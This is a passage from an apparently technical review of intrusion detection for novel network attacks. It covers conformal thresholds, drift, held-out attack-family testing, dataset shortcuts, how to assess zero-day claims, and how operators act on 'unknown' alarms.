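Some researchers set the threshold by first choosing what share of all traffic the detector may reject. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Annals of Computer Science and Information Systems, 2025), Meiri, Dubin and colleagues tested how this choice affects two novelty scores, ODIN and GradBP. GradBP measures how strongly an input would change the network's weights if training continued, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs would change them more.

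Their classifier used only the sizes and directions of the first 100 packets. It separated benign traffic from malware with 98% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 73% when the test included malware from outside the training data. The table shows the effect of rejecting more traffic.

| All traffic rejected | ODIN: unknown flows caught | ODIN: known flows rejected | GradBP: unknown flows caught | GradBP: known flows rejected |
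|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 18% | 82% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 41% | 98% | 33% |

ODIN and GradBP were equally good at a rejection rate of 10%, but GradBP was clearly better at 30% and 50%. A comparison at a single rate can therefore pick the wrong method for an operator who needs a different rate. When the task was to name eight applications, ODIN did better, catching 70% of unknown flows at a rejection rate of 30% while GradBP caught 59%. Meiri and colleagues say that moving from 10% to 30% raises detection by up to 50 percentage points while rejecting less than 10 points more known traffic. That is true of GradBP on the malware task, but ODIN rejected 15 points more.

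They also tried adding an "unknown" class, which caught 86% of unknown malware and rejected only 2% of known flows. But they trained that class on examples from the same malware dataset that supplied the unknowns, so this did not test detection of novel attacks.

The study's rejection rates are too high for a live network. Its figures imply that about a quarter of the test flows were novel. If only 200 of a million daily flows were novel, GradBP's middle setting would catch 164 of them but also reject about 120,000 known flows, so about one rejected flow in 700 would be novel. Even the 10% setting would reject about 30,000 known flows a day. The study is better evidence of how the two scores compare than of what rejection rate an operator could accept.

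### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods turn a score into a rejection rule with a stated error rate. They use a calibration set of n benign flows kept out of training and give each new flow a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration flows that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the flow if p is at most the chosen rate α. If only four of 999 calibration flows score higher than a new flow, its p is 5/1,000, so a detector with α = 1% flags it. A benign flow of the same kind as the calibration flows is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and raising a false alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this holds largely regardless of the scoring model. A poor scoring model keeps about the same false-alarm rate but catches few attacks.

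The necessary assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the calibration flows and future benign flows would be equally likely in any order. Network traffic satisfies this only roughly, because flows come in bursts and change with the time of day.

The stated rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 flows and α = 1%, the true rate for a particular set usually lies between 0.5% and 1.7%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose a stricter cutoff that keeps the true rate below α with high probability. Here, flagging only flows with p of at most 0.5% keeps it below 1% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

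An operator may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false, which depends strongly on base rates. In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) pair every new flow with a stored benign one and give both the same weight, which is larger for places or times where attacks are more likely. They estimate the number of false alarms from the stored flows that look more suspicious than their partners and pass the cutoff. If 100 new flows pass and 9 stored ones do, the estimated false share is (1 + 9)/100, or 10%. The method requires only that each benign pair be exchangeable, so it suits attacks that cluster in time, but it needs as many stored benign flows as new ones.

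Koistinen and colleagues applied a conformal threshold to the SWaT water-treatment testbed. Their model reconstructs ten-second windows of readings or traffic and scores each window by the increase in error since the previous one. They set α at 0.1%, which allows about one false alarm every three hours. For the 41 attacks in the 2015 recording, the table compares this threshold with one chosen to maximise F1.

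| Input | Best-F1 threshold: false-positive rate | Best-F1 threshold: attacks found | Conformal threshold: false-positive rate | Conformal threshold: attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor and actuator readings | 0.4% | 15 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Flow data and message contents | 0.6% | 16 | 0.1% | 22 |
| Flow data alone | 88% | 36 | 0.1% | 9 |

With the conformal threshold, the model found more attacks and raised fewer false alarms on the first two inputs. Making the threshold stricter on the same score cannot increase the number of attacks found, so part of the gain must come from the different score. A score based on sudden increases could miss an attack that builds up slowly. When the model used only flow data, it found nine attacks, but Koistinen and colleagues concluded that it did so by chance, because the alarms pointed to the wrong controllers.

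The six-day baseline left too few calibration windows to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Some industrial operators consider even one false alarm every six months excessive. Meeting their standard would require a rate of about one in a million, roughly a thousand times lower.

Conformal methods can also give each flow a set of possible labels, consisting of every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than a calibrated limit. With 300 calibration flows, setting the limit at the 286th-lowest of their correct labels' scores guarantees that the set contains the correct label for at least 95% of exchangeable flows on average. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) sends a flow to an analyst if its set is empty or contains more than one label. An empty set is the closest equivalent of "unknown".

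Li tested how a large language model, fine-tuned to classify flows under five labels, performs when an attacker changes features such as packet counts and durations. On CIC-IDS2018, the altered flows reduced coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label) from the intended 95% to 39%. Calibrating on flows altered in the same way restored coverage to 95%, but the average set then contained 4.2 of the five labels, which made it almost useless to an analyst. On HIKARI-2021, the same recalibration restored coverage with little more than one label per set. An attacker who could query the model's own scores still lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points after recalibration.

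Average coverage can also be high when coverage of a rare class is poor. One class in HIKARI-2021 had only 48% coverage, and setting a separate limit for each class raised that to 98%. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the general rule, which applies the same calculation to each class's own calibration examples. For 95% coverage, a class needs at least 19 calibration examples. The smallest attack class in Wilkie and colleagues' data has only 11 examples, so its limit would have to accept every flow to guarantee that coverage.

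The false-alarm guarantee breaks if benign traffic changes. It still holds when only a new attack appears, but it does not cover whether the detector flags that attack. Label sets have the same gap, because none of the known labels is correct for a novel attack. If the classifier confidently mislabels the attack, the set contains only the wrong label and looks like a reliable verdict.

### When the threshold drifts

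Koistinen and colleagues observed such a change at SWaT. When they ran the 2015 model on normal operation from 2017, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour. The alarms came repeatedly from the same few sensors, which suggested a change in the readings rather than a spreading attack.

Recalibrating on the 2017 data kept the false-positive rate at its target on the 2019 recordings, but the model no longer detected attacks well. A new threshold can compensate for a general rise in scores, but it can't restore the separation between normal operation and attacks once the plant's behaviour has changed. Retraining the sensor model on 2017 data also maintained its false-positive rate, but the model still detected the 2019 attacks poorly.

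*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the response to drift. Its detector rejects a flow if 1 minus the probability of the predicted class is above that class's limit. It processes traffic in batches, and when low-confidence predictions indicate drift, it retrains and recalibrates on recent flows. The batches shrink when drift is frequent and grow when traffic is stable. In a test that moved a detector from UNSW-NB15 to a laboratory network of household devices, this method needed 7 recalibrations and had an F1 score of 0.986, compared with 3,133 recalibrations and a score of 0.982 when checking after every flow.

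Barrett and colleagues tested only benign and malicious labels, mostly with flooding attacks, and leave unseen attack families to future work. The version they consider most practical calibrates on the same flows that trained its model. Those flows usually look more familiar than new ones, so the limits are probably too strict and the stated error rate no longer holds exactly. An automatic update can also lead the detector to accept an intrusion as normal, as retraining a filter can, and here the attack itself can cause the drift signal that triggers the update.

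An operator can watch for drift by comparing the daily number of false alarms with the budget. If the budget is 100 and alarms are independent, chance alone would rarely take the count above 130. In practice, alarms come in bursts, so a rise that lasts several days is better evidence than one bad day. The typical score of ordinary traffic is also useful because it can shift before many flows cross the threshold. A count far below the budget also needs attention, since the threshold may have become too loose to catch anything.

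A planned change, such as new equipment or a new production schedule, is a good time to reset the threshold, once staff have checked that the new traffic is clean. Growth is another good time, because doubling the traffic at the same false-positive rate doubles the number of alarms. In Canale's simulation, making the network ten times larger halved the share of attacks found within the budget. If alarms rise without explanation, staff should investigate before resetting the threshold. Running the old threshold alongside the new one for a while would show which flows no longer raise alarms. Keeping the original calibration data would help expose an intruder who shifts the traffic gradually so that each reset accepts slightly more.

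## Testing on attacks left out of training

Researchers cannot test a detector on attacks that nobody has seen yet, so they simulate a novel attack by removing a labelled attack type from the training data and checking how the detector responds to it. Most published accuracy figures instead come from tests that contain no novel attacks.

### Why a random split contains no novel attacks

The usual test shuffles all the flows in a dataset, trains on about 80% of them and tests on the rest. Any attack type with more than a handful of flows will almost certainly appear in both parts. Even for Heartbleed, which has only 11 flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, the chance that all 11 fall in the test part is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 50 million. The test therefore measures how well the detector handles new flows from attack types it was trained on.

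Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) point out in *A False Sense of Security?* that such a test is informative only if traffic after deployment resembles the training data. They consider this assumption reasonable for classifying images or text but not for security, because attackers keep changing their tools and nobody can list every attack in advance.

A random split also inflates the detector's scores on known attacks. One run of a password-guessing tool can produce thousands of nearly identical flows, and shuffling puts some of them in both the training and test sets. The detector can then score well by matching near copies, a problem known as leakage. Campos lists published results from random splits, including 100% test accuracy for a decision tree on UNSW-NB15.

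To avoid the leak, Campos trained on all attack campaigns but one and tested on the remaining one. Many public datasets do not mark campaigns, so Campos used days to approximate some of them. An attack type staged on a single day cannot then be in both the training and the test data, so Campos merged such types with similar ones or dropped them. This kind of split is impossible with some standardised versions of the datasets, which put all flows in one file without time boundaries. Holding out a campaign tests whether the detector recognises a new instance of a known attack, so researchers who want to test it on novel attacks have to hold out the whole type.

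### The protocol

A held-out-family test has five steps:

1. Choose one attack family and remove all its flows from the training data.
2. Retrain the detector from scratch on benign traffic and the remaining families.
3. Reset the alarm threshold on benign flows kept out of training, so that a fixed share of them, such as 1%, raises an alarm. If the detector has a separate novelty threshold, reset it on known attacks kept out of training.
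4. Run the detector on new benign flows, known attacks and the held-out family. Record the actual false-positive rate, the detection rate, the recognition rate and the share of known attacks labelled unknown.
5. Repeat for every family and for several random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in sampling and training.

The held-out attack family has to stay out of every choice, including which features to keep, how to scale them and where to set the thresholds. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, apply this rule strictly, holding each of seven attack families out of training, recalibration and all threshold setting. Their detectors read web requests and can close a request as benign, raise an alert or escalate it for a closer look.

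Retraining changes the scale of the detector's scores, so the full detector's thresholds no longer apply. Without step 3, the test would compare detectors that raise different numbers of false alarms.

Step 5 is necessary because the result of a single run can be misleading. Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, ten times without path traversal, an attack that requests files outside a website's own folder. At a threshold that escalated 5% of benign requests, the detector escalated between 50% and 81% of these attacks, depending on the run. It escalated nearly all of them when path traversal was included in training. It gave between 37% and 60% of the unseen attacks a less than 5% probability of being an attack, so it was often confidently wrong.

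The protocol takes computing time but needs no new data. Zaro's main experiment, with six families, five seeds and four detectors, took 76 minutes on one graphics processor, including the tests on altered attacks.

### What the test exposed in industrial detectors

Kus and colleagues applied the method to industrial control systems, where published detection rates often exceeded 99%. They used 274,628 packets from a gas-pipeline testbed with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the packets belonged to attacks, which fell into 35 types in seven categories. They tested a Random Forest, a support vector machine (SVM) and a recurrent neural network, which processes packets in sequence. All three detectors had public code, and other researchers had already reproduced their results.

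The team ran two experiments, each with five splits of the data. In the "all but one" experiment, they removed one category or one attack type from the training data and measured the detection rate on it. In the "only one" experiment, they trained on benign traffic and a single category or type, then tested on all the others. The second experiment helps explain the first because it shows which other attacks a detector learns to recognize from training on each one.

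Detection fell most for commands that change the plant's settings, a category with 12 attack types. The Random Forest caught 97.8% of them after normal training and 2.2% when the category was left out of training. For commands that change the state of devices, such as the pump, the recurrent network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision, the share of alarms that were real, barely changed in any of these tests, so it did not reveal the drop in detection.

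Attacks that misuse function codes were the exception. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol, a function code is the number that specifies which operation a controller should perform. Without training on these attacks, the Random Forest caught 100% of them and the recurrent network 99.9%, but the SVM caught only 54.1%. The first two detectors probably did well because the reconnaissance category, which stayed in the training data, also uses function codes that never occur in the plant's normal traffic. The "only one" experiment supports this explanation, since training on either category alone let these two detectors catch most of the other.

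Similar overlap accounts for most of the other partial successes. Two categories inject false pressure readings in different ways. The Random Forest caught 55.8% of the attacks in one of them after training on the other six categories, and 55.0% after training only on the related category. The other five categories added less than one percentage point.

A detector trained on a subtle attack may also catch cruder versions of it, but the reverse does not always hold. One attack in the false-readings category sends random pressure values mostly within the normal range, such as 7.52, while the other two send values such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹. All three detectors lost much of their ability to catch the in-range attack when it was left out of training, even though the other two remained. But a Random Forest trained only on the in-range attack also caught many of the out-of-range ones.

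The result also depends on how many related attack types are held out. Removing a single type of settings attack usually did little harm, because a similar attack that changed the same value stayed in the training data. Removing all 12 types caused the fall to 2.2%. A researcher who held out only one type at a time could have reported that the same Random Forest detects new attacks well.

Kus and colleagues conclude that these detectors behave much more like signature systems than anomaly detectors. The two experiments make that convincing for the three detectors tested, but it is less certain how broadly the conclusion applies, since the evidence comes from one testbed. To include more detectors, the researchers wrote to the developers of four others, but they received only one reply, a refusal, and their own reimplementations did not reproduce the published results. Each detector also kept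 its own threshold, so the tests do not show how much a stricter or looser setting would have changed the results. The figures are detection rates, so they do not show how a multi-class detector would have labeled the attacks.

### Held-out families at a 1% false-positive rate

Zaro compared four detectors on the corrected release of CIC-IDS2017: a Random Forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network (which slides small filters along the list of features) and a transformer adapted to tables. Zaro removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which can identify the attacking machines, and 384,746 exact duplicates, nearly a fifth of the usable flows. This left 1.7 million flows with 82 features. To compare the detectors at a false-positive rate an operator could choose, Zaro set each detector's threshold at the score that only 1% of 20,000 benign validation flows exceeded.

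All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. The table gives the average percentage of each attack family that they caught when that family was left out of training.

| Held-out family | Test flows per run | Random Forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Distributed denial of service | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
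| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Average of the six | | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

Four detectors that had similar results on known attacks differed by more than 50 percentage points on unseen ones. As with the pressure readings, training on one kind of flood helped detect the other in only one direction. The neural networks trained on ordinary denial of service caught every distributed flood, but those trained on distributed floods caught only about 4% of ordinary denial of service.

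Some of the averages are far from the result of any single run. The Random Forest caught 48% of port scans on average, but between 81% and 85% with two of the seeds and between 23% and 26% with the other three. The transformer caught most of the botnet family in one run and none of it in the other four. These runs differed only in the random choice of training flows and starting values. An operator trains a detector once and would not know whether it came from a good run or a bad one. Zaro draws no conclusions about botnet or web attacks individually, because they have so few flows.

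Weighting every flow equally, rather than every family, raises the Random Forest's average from 76% to 85% and XGBoost's from 40% to 70%, because most of the flows come from floods, which are easy to detect. Weighting families equally better indicates how a detector will do on the next novel attack, since nothing suggests that attack will be a flood.

AUROC ranked the detectors incorrectly. XGBoost averaged 0.966 on unseen families and the Random Forest averaged 0.963, but XGBoost caught about half as much as the Random Forest at the 1% setting. On port scans, for example, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but a detection rate of only 10%.

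Zaro also trained an isolation forest and an autoencoder on benign flows only, to test whether the unseen attack families were detectable at all at this setting. On average the isolation forest caught 10.5% of them and the autoencoder 4.6%, despite AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90. Benign traffic contains many unusual flows, and an attack is caught only if it looks more unusual than nearly all of them. However, the isolation forest caught 61% of port scans, more than any supervised detector did. A benign-only model may therefore be worth adding for particular attacks even if it is weak overall.

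Zaro built simple open-set detectors by retraining the Random Forest and XGBoost to name the known attack families and adding a check on the largest softmax probability. The multi-class Random Forest caught an average of 67.0% of attacks from unseen families, down from 76.2% for the binary version, while XGBoost improved from 40.2% to 52.7%. Most of XGBoost's gain came from botnet traffic, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9%. Neither model caught more than 28% of port scans or web attacks.

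These detection rates count an attack as caught even if the detector gave it the wrong label, such as a botnet flow labelled "port scan". At the 1% setting, the detector flagged exactly the same share of each family as a simpler rule that uses only the probability of benign traffic. The results therefore give no evidence that the model detected anything new about the flows.

Zaro repeated the test with a split by time, training on the earliest 70% of each family and testing on the latest 30%. The Random Forest still detected 99.5% of known attacks and XGBoost 99.8%, but the convolutional network detected 96.2%. Average detection of unseen families fell by between 3 and 8 percentage points. The random split was not the source of the original result, because it does not leak a held-out family into training.

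On the corrected CIC-IDS2018 data, with three seeds and without the transformer, the averages were 83.3% for the Random Forest, 71.0% for XGBoost and 28.5% for the convolutional network. The tree-based detectors were again weak on port scans and web attacks, but they caught all the unseen password guessing, up from 57% and 4% on the 2017 data. An attack family's name is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to detect on another network. The difficulty depends on how the attack tool behaves, what else is in the training data and what the benign traffic looks like.

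*Altered attacks are a poor substitute for unseen families.* Zaro originally planned to test novelty with altered versions of known attacks, using held-out families to check whether that test was realistic. It was not, and the mismatch became the subject of the paper. Detection of altered attacks exceeded detection of unseen families by 24 to 72 percentage points on the 2017 data and by 16 to 68 on the 2018 data. The only finding common to both measures was that tree-based detectors did better than neural networks. XGBoost was as robust to alterations as the Random Forest but caught about half as much of the unseen families. An altered attack stays close to the original, so a detector can resist alteration without having learned anything about attacks elsewhere in the feature space.

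### When an excellent score hides a complete miss

A detector can have a high overall score and still miss every attack from the families left out of its training. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, a study of new entropy-based flow features, researchers removed botnet and infiltration attacks from the CIC-IDS2017 training data. They then tested a Random Forest and LightGBM (a boosted-tree model) on 182,177 benign flows and 159 attack flows, 157 of which were botnet traffic. Neither detector caught any of the attacks with any of three feature sets, yet the F1 score, weighted by class size, stayed between 0.974 and 0.998.

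A detector that labeled every flow benign would have a precision of 182,177/182,336 = 0.9991 and a recall of 1 on benign flows, which gives an F1 of 0.9996 for the benign class and 0 for the attacks. Weighted by class size, its average F1 would be 0.9987, slightly higher than that of every detector in the test. Two of the six combinations did worse than this, because they found no attacks and raised about 7,400 and 8,700 false alarms, each between 4% and 5% of the benign flows.

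Zaro's Random Forest caught 94% of unseen botnet traffic from the same five days of recordings, which seems to contradict the entropy study. The choice of threshold explains at most part of the difference. Catching 94% at a false-positive rate of 1% requires an AUROC of at least 0.93, but the Random Forest in the entropy study had 0.43 with ordinary flow features, which is worse than chance. No threshold could have brought it close to Zaro's figure at that false-positive rate. The studies also cleaned the data differently, used different features and sampled different numbers of each kind of flow for training. A published detection rate for a held-out family therefore depends on the whole procedure, not just on the model and the attack.

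The same researchers also trained on flows from Monday to Thursday and replayed all 703,000 flows from Friday in order. Most of Friday's attacks were port scans and distributed floods. LightGBM's AUROC was 0.84 with ordinary features and 0.86 with the new ones added, but it caught only 8% of the attacks. Using the training data to choose a different threshold did not help, because the scores of Friday's attacks had shifted below it.

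### A test on substation traffic

There is less evidence of this kind from electricity networks. *Evaluating the capability of machine learning models to detect unknown cyberattacks* (2026) compares seven supervised models with three anomaly detectors on traffic from the SANDI-2024 dataset, leaving one attack type out of training at a time. The traffic uses IEC 104, a protocol that control centres use to monitor and operate remote substations. When every attack type was in training, the models were nearly perfect. When one was left out, the results depended strongly on which type it was and on the decision threshold.

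Extra Trees, a relative of the Random Forest that chooses its splits more randomly, had the best average among the supervised models, and the local outlier factor had the best balance among the anomaly detectors. These results point in the same direction as the gas-pipeline and CIC results. Adjusting the threshold also greatly improved detection of the hardest unseen attack. An operator could count on that improvement only if the new threshold met the false-alarm budget and could be chosen without having seen the attack. Otherwise, the adjusted figure is the best result possible with hindsight.

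### Errors and shortcuts in the data

A held-out-family test can still produce wrong results if the data are faulty. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the faults that users reported in CIC-IDS2017 and its 2018 successor, including duplicated packets and features, wrongly built flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels. Other researchers repaired or replaced the software that turns packets into flows and reprocessed the original recordings, producing improved versions of both datasets and a separate one, LYCOS-IDS2017.

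Wrong labels can raise or lower a held-out result. If some flows from the removed attack family are labeled benign, they stay in the training data, and the detector learns to treat the attack as harmless. If some benign flows are labeled as the attack, correctly passing them counts as an error. Duplicates make a test look larger than it is, since a thousand copies of one flow are still a single example.

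*Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds that attacks and benign traffic in the CIC datasets are unrealistically separated in time. A feature that changes over the day can help identify the attack sessions. A detector may flag a held-out family because it arrived during such a session, which would not help on a real network.

Such shortcuts are common enough that researchers should look for them before trusting any result. In the entropy-feature study, a single feature of UNSW-NB15 separated attacks from benign traffic with an AUROC of 0.989. That feature is the source's time-to-live, a counter that each router lowers by one. Its starting value depends on the sending machine, so it reflects the laboratory setup more than the attacks. Alalawi's XGBoost detector caught at least 98% of each of six held-out families on this dataset, but if it could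 use this feature, it may have recognized the attacking machines rather than the attacks. The distributed file of the 2018 CIC data includes a column that encodes the label, which researchers could leave among the features by mistake.

Kisielewicz and colleagues found a shortcut in a public collection of web attacks. The collection's software sent every attack in the same simple request, while the benign requests came from real browsing. A classifier given only the request format, without the attack text, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers placed the attack texts inside real requests, the same classifier's AUROC fell to 0.496, which is chance level. A similar check would work for flows. If a classifier can tell attack from benign traffic using only time-to-live, port numbers and the time of day, testing on that dataset cannot show that a detector recognises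 attacks.

Another test used "benign twins" of recent exploits, which are the same requests with the attack replaced by a legitimate value. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, escalated 37% of these. Detectors trained on older exploits escalated half or more. Much of these detectors' apparent skill at finding new exploits therefore came from recognising the kind of request that scanning tools send.

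The developer of a pretrained model may have already trained it on the held-out family. Jev and a similar model, Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of every held-out family at a 5% benign budget, but these attacks have been public for years. A fairer test uses exploits published after a model's release. Jev escalated all nine such exploits available for its test, and Clef escalated four of five. These results are encouraging, but there are too few exploits for them to be conclusive, and Jev's nine successes are less impressive because it also tends to escalate harmless twins.

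The substation dataset may have the same problem. Its benign traffic came from real substations, while its attacks came from a laboratory simulation. A model could detect the known attacks almost perfectly by learning to tell the two sources apart, and this would also help it detect a held-out attack from the same laboratory. The results depend strongly on attack type, which suggests that this did not happen throughout, but only a test with attacks and benign traffic from the same place could rule it out.

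### How to check a claim of "99% zero-day detection"

*A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (Hossain, Turja and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.07% accuracy in detecting unknown attacks. The system runs an anomaly detector on each of two datasets of traffic from connected devices to pick out abnormal flows. It then measures how far the anomalies of one dataset are from those of the other and keeps about 10,000 of the most distant. It uses these flows to train an agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The questions below apply to any claim of this kind, and this paper illustrates most of them.

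1. What is the 99% a percentage of? Here it is the accuracy on a file of unseen data, which depends on the mix of flows in that file. The share of "zero-day" samples that the agent identified was 93.94%. A reader can also work out what a detector that always gives the same answer would score on the same file.

2. How did the researchers decide which samples were zero-day? Hossain and colleagues used a distance. Samples at or above the 80th percentile counted as zero-day and the rest did not. This means that about a fifth of the data used to set the cutoff would count as zero-day even if it contained no new type of attack. A distance also selected the flows that trained the agent, so the labels and the detector share the same idea of novelty. Hossain and colleagues do not state whether the agent receives the distance as an input. Even if it does not, it can learn the rule from the flow's features,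 and the 93.94% then measures how well it imitates a distance cutoff.

3. Does the novelty signal work by itself? The best of the three distances they compared had an AUROC of 0.5048, which is chance. They attribute this to the large excess of attacks over benign flows. But AUROC compares randomly chosen pairs, one from each group, so unequal group sizes do not pull it towards 0.5. Two of the distances, Euclidean and Manhattan, also gave almost identical values. That happens when nearly all the difference between two samples lies in a single feature, so the "zero-day" label may amount to a cutoff on one large number.

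4. Did the unseen data influence the design? Hossain and colleagues chose the agent's settings by a combined score that gave 60% of the weight to accuracy on the unseen file. The file was therefore part of the tuning. A clean test would have used other attacks to choose the settings and opened the unseen file once, at the end.

5. How new were the unseen attacks? They withheld some attack classes from both datasets, and a reader needs the list, because a new flood is easy to catch for a detector that has trained on others. Floods dominate the extracted anomalies, with one type making up 57%. The second dataset is also a compilation of nine older ones, so the reader should check whether the two datasets overlap.

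6. How many false alarms does the complete system raise? The reported false-positive rate of 2.21% would mean about 22,000 false alarms on a network with a million benign flows a day. That figure describes the agent, which trained only on attack data. The autoencoder that selects anomalies from the first dataset wrongly flagged 349,629 of about a million benign flows, or 35%. The alarm rate that matters to an operator is the rate for ordinary traffic that passes through every stage.

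7. What were the results for each family and each run? The 99.07% is a single figure for all the unseen data. Zaro's port scans show why that is not enough, since one average covered runs that caught 23% and 85% of the family. The number of flows matters as well. With 32 test flows, as in Zaro's web attacks, each flow is worth three percentage points.

8. Did the detector recognise the attack as new, or only raise an alarm? Hossain and colleagues do ask the agent to mark samples as zero-day, which is closer to recognition than the figures from Kus and colleagues or Zaro. Because the mark refers to distance and not to attack type, it would give credit for flagging an extreme example of a known flood and none for a new attack with ordinary feature values. To support a claim of recognition, the researchers would need to label the test flows by type, and to report how many flows of the held-out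 types the detector called unknown and how many known attacks it called unknown by mistake.

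## What operators of critical infrastructure need from the verdict

When a detector names a known attack, staff can follow a response written and rehearsed in advance. If it reports an unknown attack, they have no prepared response, so they have to find out what is happening, save the evidence before it disappears, and decide whether to isolate equipment that may be unsafe to stop.

In a plant, the right response also depends on what the attack does to the equipment. A sudden jump in the readings that points to a slammed valve may require an immediate safety shutdown, while a slow drift in a sensor may only require recalibration over several hours (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026, *Between Zeros and Ones*). A binary alarm gives operators the same signal for both.

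### One alarm, three verdicts

Suppose a detector at a water works raises an alarm at two in the morning on traffic from an engineering laptop to the controller of the chlorine dosing pump. An intruder has used a contractor's password to change the pump's calibration, so the pump delivers half as much chlorine as the control room's screens show. The commands are well formed and come from a permitted machine.

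If the detector was trained on unauthorised changes of settings, it can name this attack correctly. The operator can then follow the prepared response, which is to switch the pump to manual control, measure the chlorine by hand, restore the last approved settings and lock the contractor's account.

A closed-set detector that has never trained on such changes might classify the burst of commands as a denial-of-service attack. The prepared response then limits traffic to the controller. The control room loses some of its live readings, and the pump continues to underdose. The alarms stop because the traffic has stopped, so the operator may believe the response worked.

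If the verdict is "unknown", the operator knows that no written response fits. She phones the contractor, who has not connected to anything that night, and a hand measurement shows too little chlorine. Staff save the recorded packets and copy the controller's program and settings before changing anything. They then have to decide what to isolate. Unplugging the controller from the network would block further commands but leave the false calibration in place. Stopping the pump would send undisinfected water to the town unless the reservoir held enough treated water. They choose manual control, as they would have done sooner if the detector had named the attack correctly.

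If the contractor had been recalibrating the pump, checking the "unknown" verdict would have taken a phone call and a hand measurement. Most such verdicts will be false alarms, even when the threshold keeps these within the set limit, because real attacks are so rare.

### What staff need alongside "unknown"

The word alone gives staff nowhere to start. The table lists four things that would help, with values for the invented water works.

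| Information | Example | What it helps staff decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest known class, and the distance to it | Routine polling, at ten times the class's usual spread | Whether this is a variant of something familiar |
| Features that deviate | Commands that write settings, sent outside working hours | What to check first |
| Device and physical process | Chlorine dosing pump, with six hours of treated water in reserve | How urgent it is, and what is safe to stop |
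| Record of earlier verdicts | 23 "unknown" verdicts on this controller, 22 of them due to maintenance | How much disruption the alarm justifies |

Showing staff the nearest known class can mislead them just as a wrong name would, so the detector should always show the distance to that class as well. It should express the distance relative to the spread of the class, because operators can't interpret a raw embedding distance.

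The detector could also describe what the physical process is doing, which requires no knowledge of the attack. Kampourakis and colleagues calculate five behaviours from 60 successive readings: drift, spike, oscillation, repetition and switching. For example, with readings scaled to their normal variation,

drift = |slope of the fitted line| × R²

spike = largest change between two successive readings

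where R² measures how closely the readings follow the line. Two of the framework's designers labelled 60 attack windows by eye, and their labels matched the calculated ones in 59. That is a limited check, since they had also designed the formulas. A learned classifier did much worse. On the SWaT water-treatment data, a Random Forest had a macro-F1 of 85% when it separated attacks from normal operation and 38% when it had to name the behaviour. An operator could avoid this loss by calculating the behaviours directly for every flagged window.

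A short record of earlier verdicts can mislead. If all ten earlier verdicts on a device were false, the true share of real attacks among its alarms could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten false alarms in a row would occur about one time in twenty. Verdicts that staff closed without investigating should not count as false.

The cause of the earlier false alarms also matters. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts in security operations centres, who complained of very high false-alarm rates. The analysts attributed most of these alarms to "benign triggers", where the detector had correctly detected activity that the organisation had a legitimate reason for. A better novelty score would not remove such alarms, since a contractor's first visit really is new, but a maintenance calendar shown beside the alarm might.

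Maintenance causes the same problem on the electricity grid. NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025) for the North American grid's monitoring standard accepts that operators may suppress alerts while a turbine is under maintenance, and that a new system is likely to raise many false alarms until staff have tuned it. But an intruder could choose to act during maintenance. It would be safer to keep recording and scoring the traffic, and to review the suppressed alerts once the work is finished.

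### How CADE explains a rejected flow

A flow far from all the training data usually differs from it in many features at once, so it is hard to say which ones matter. Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE* (2021), worked on this problem for malware and network flows. They train an autoencoder with a contrastive loss, so that each class forms a cluster in the embedding. They then measure a new flow's distance d(c) from the centre of each class c:

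score = min over classes c of |d(c) − median(c)| / MAD(c)

Here median(c) is the median distance of the class's training flows from their centre, and MAD(c), the median absolute deviation, measures how much those distances vary. The system rejects a flow that scores above 3.5, so a scattered class gets a looser limit. In a class with a median of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, a flow at distance 3.0 scores 10, but a flow exactly at the centre scores 5. If that flow is also far from every other class, the system rejects it, even though it is the most typical flow possible.

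The explanation takes four steps:

1. Find the class whose centre is nearest to the rejected flow.
2. Take the training flow closest to that centre as a reference.
3. Replace some of the rejected flow's feature values with the reference's values, and measure how far the altered flow lies from the centre.
4. Search for a small set of features whose replacement brings the flow closest. These features are the explanation.

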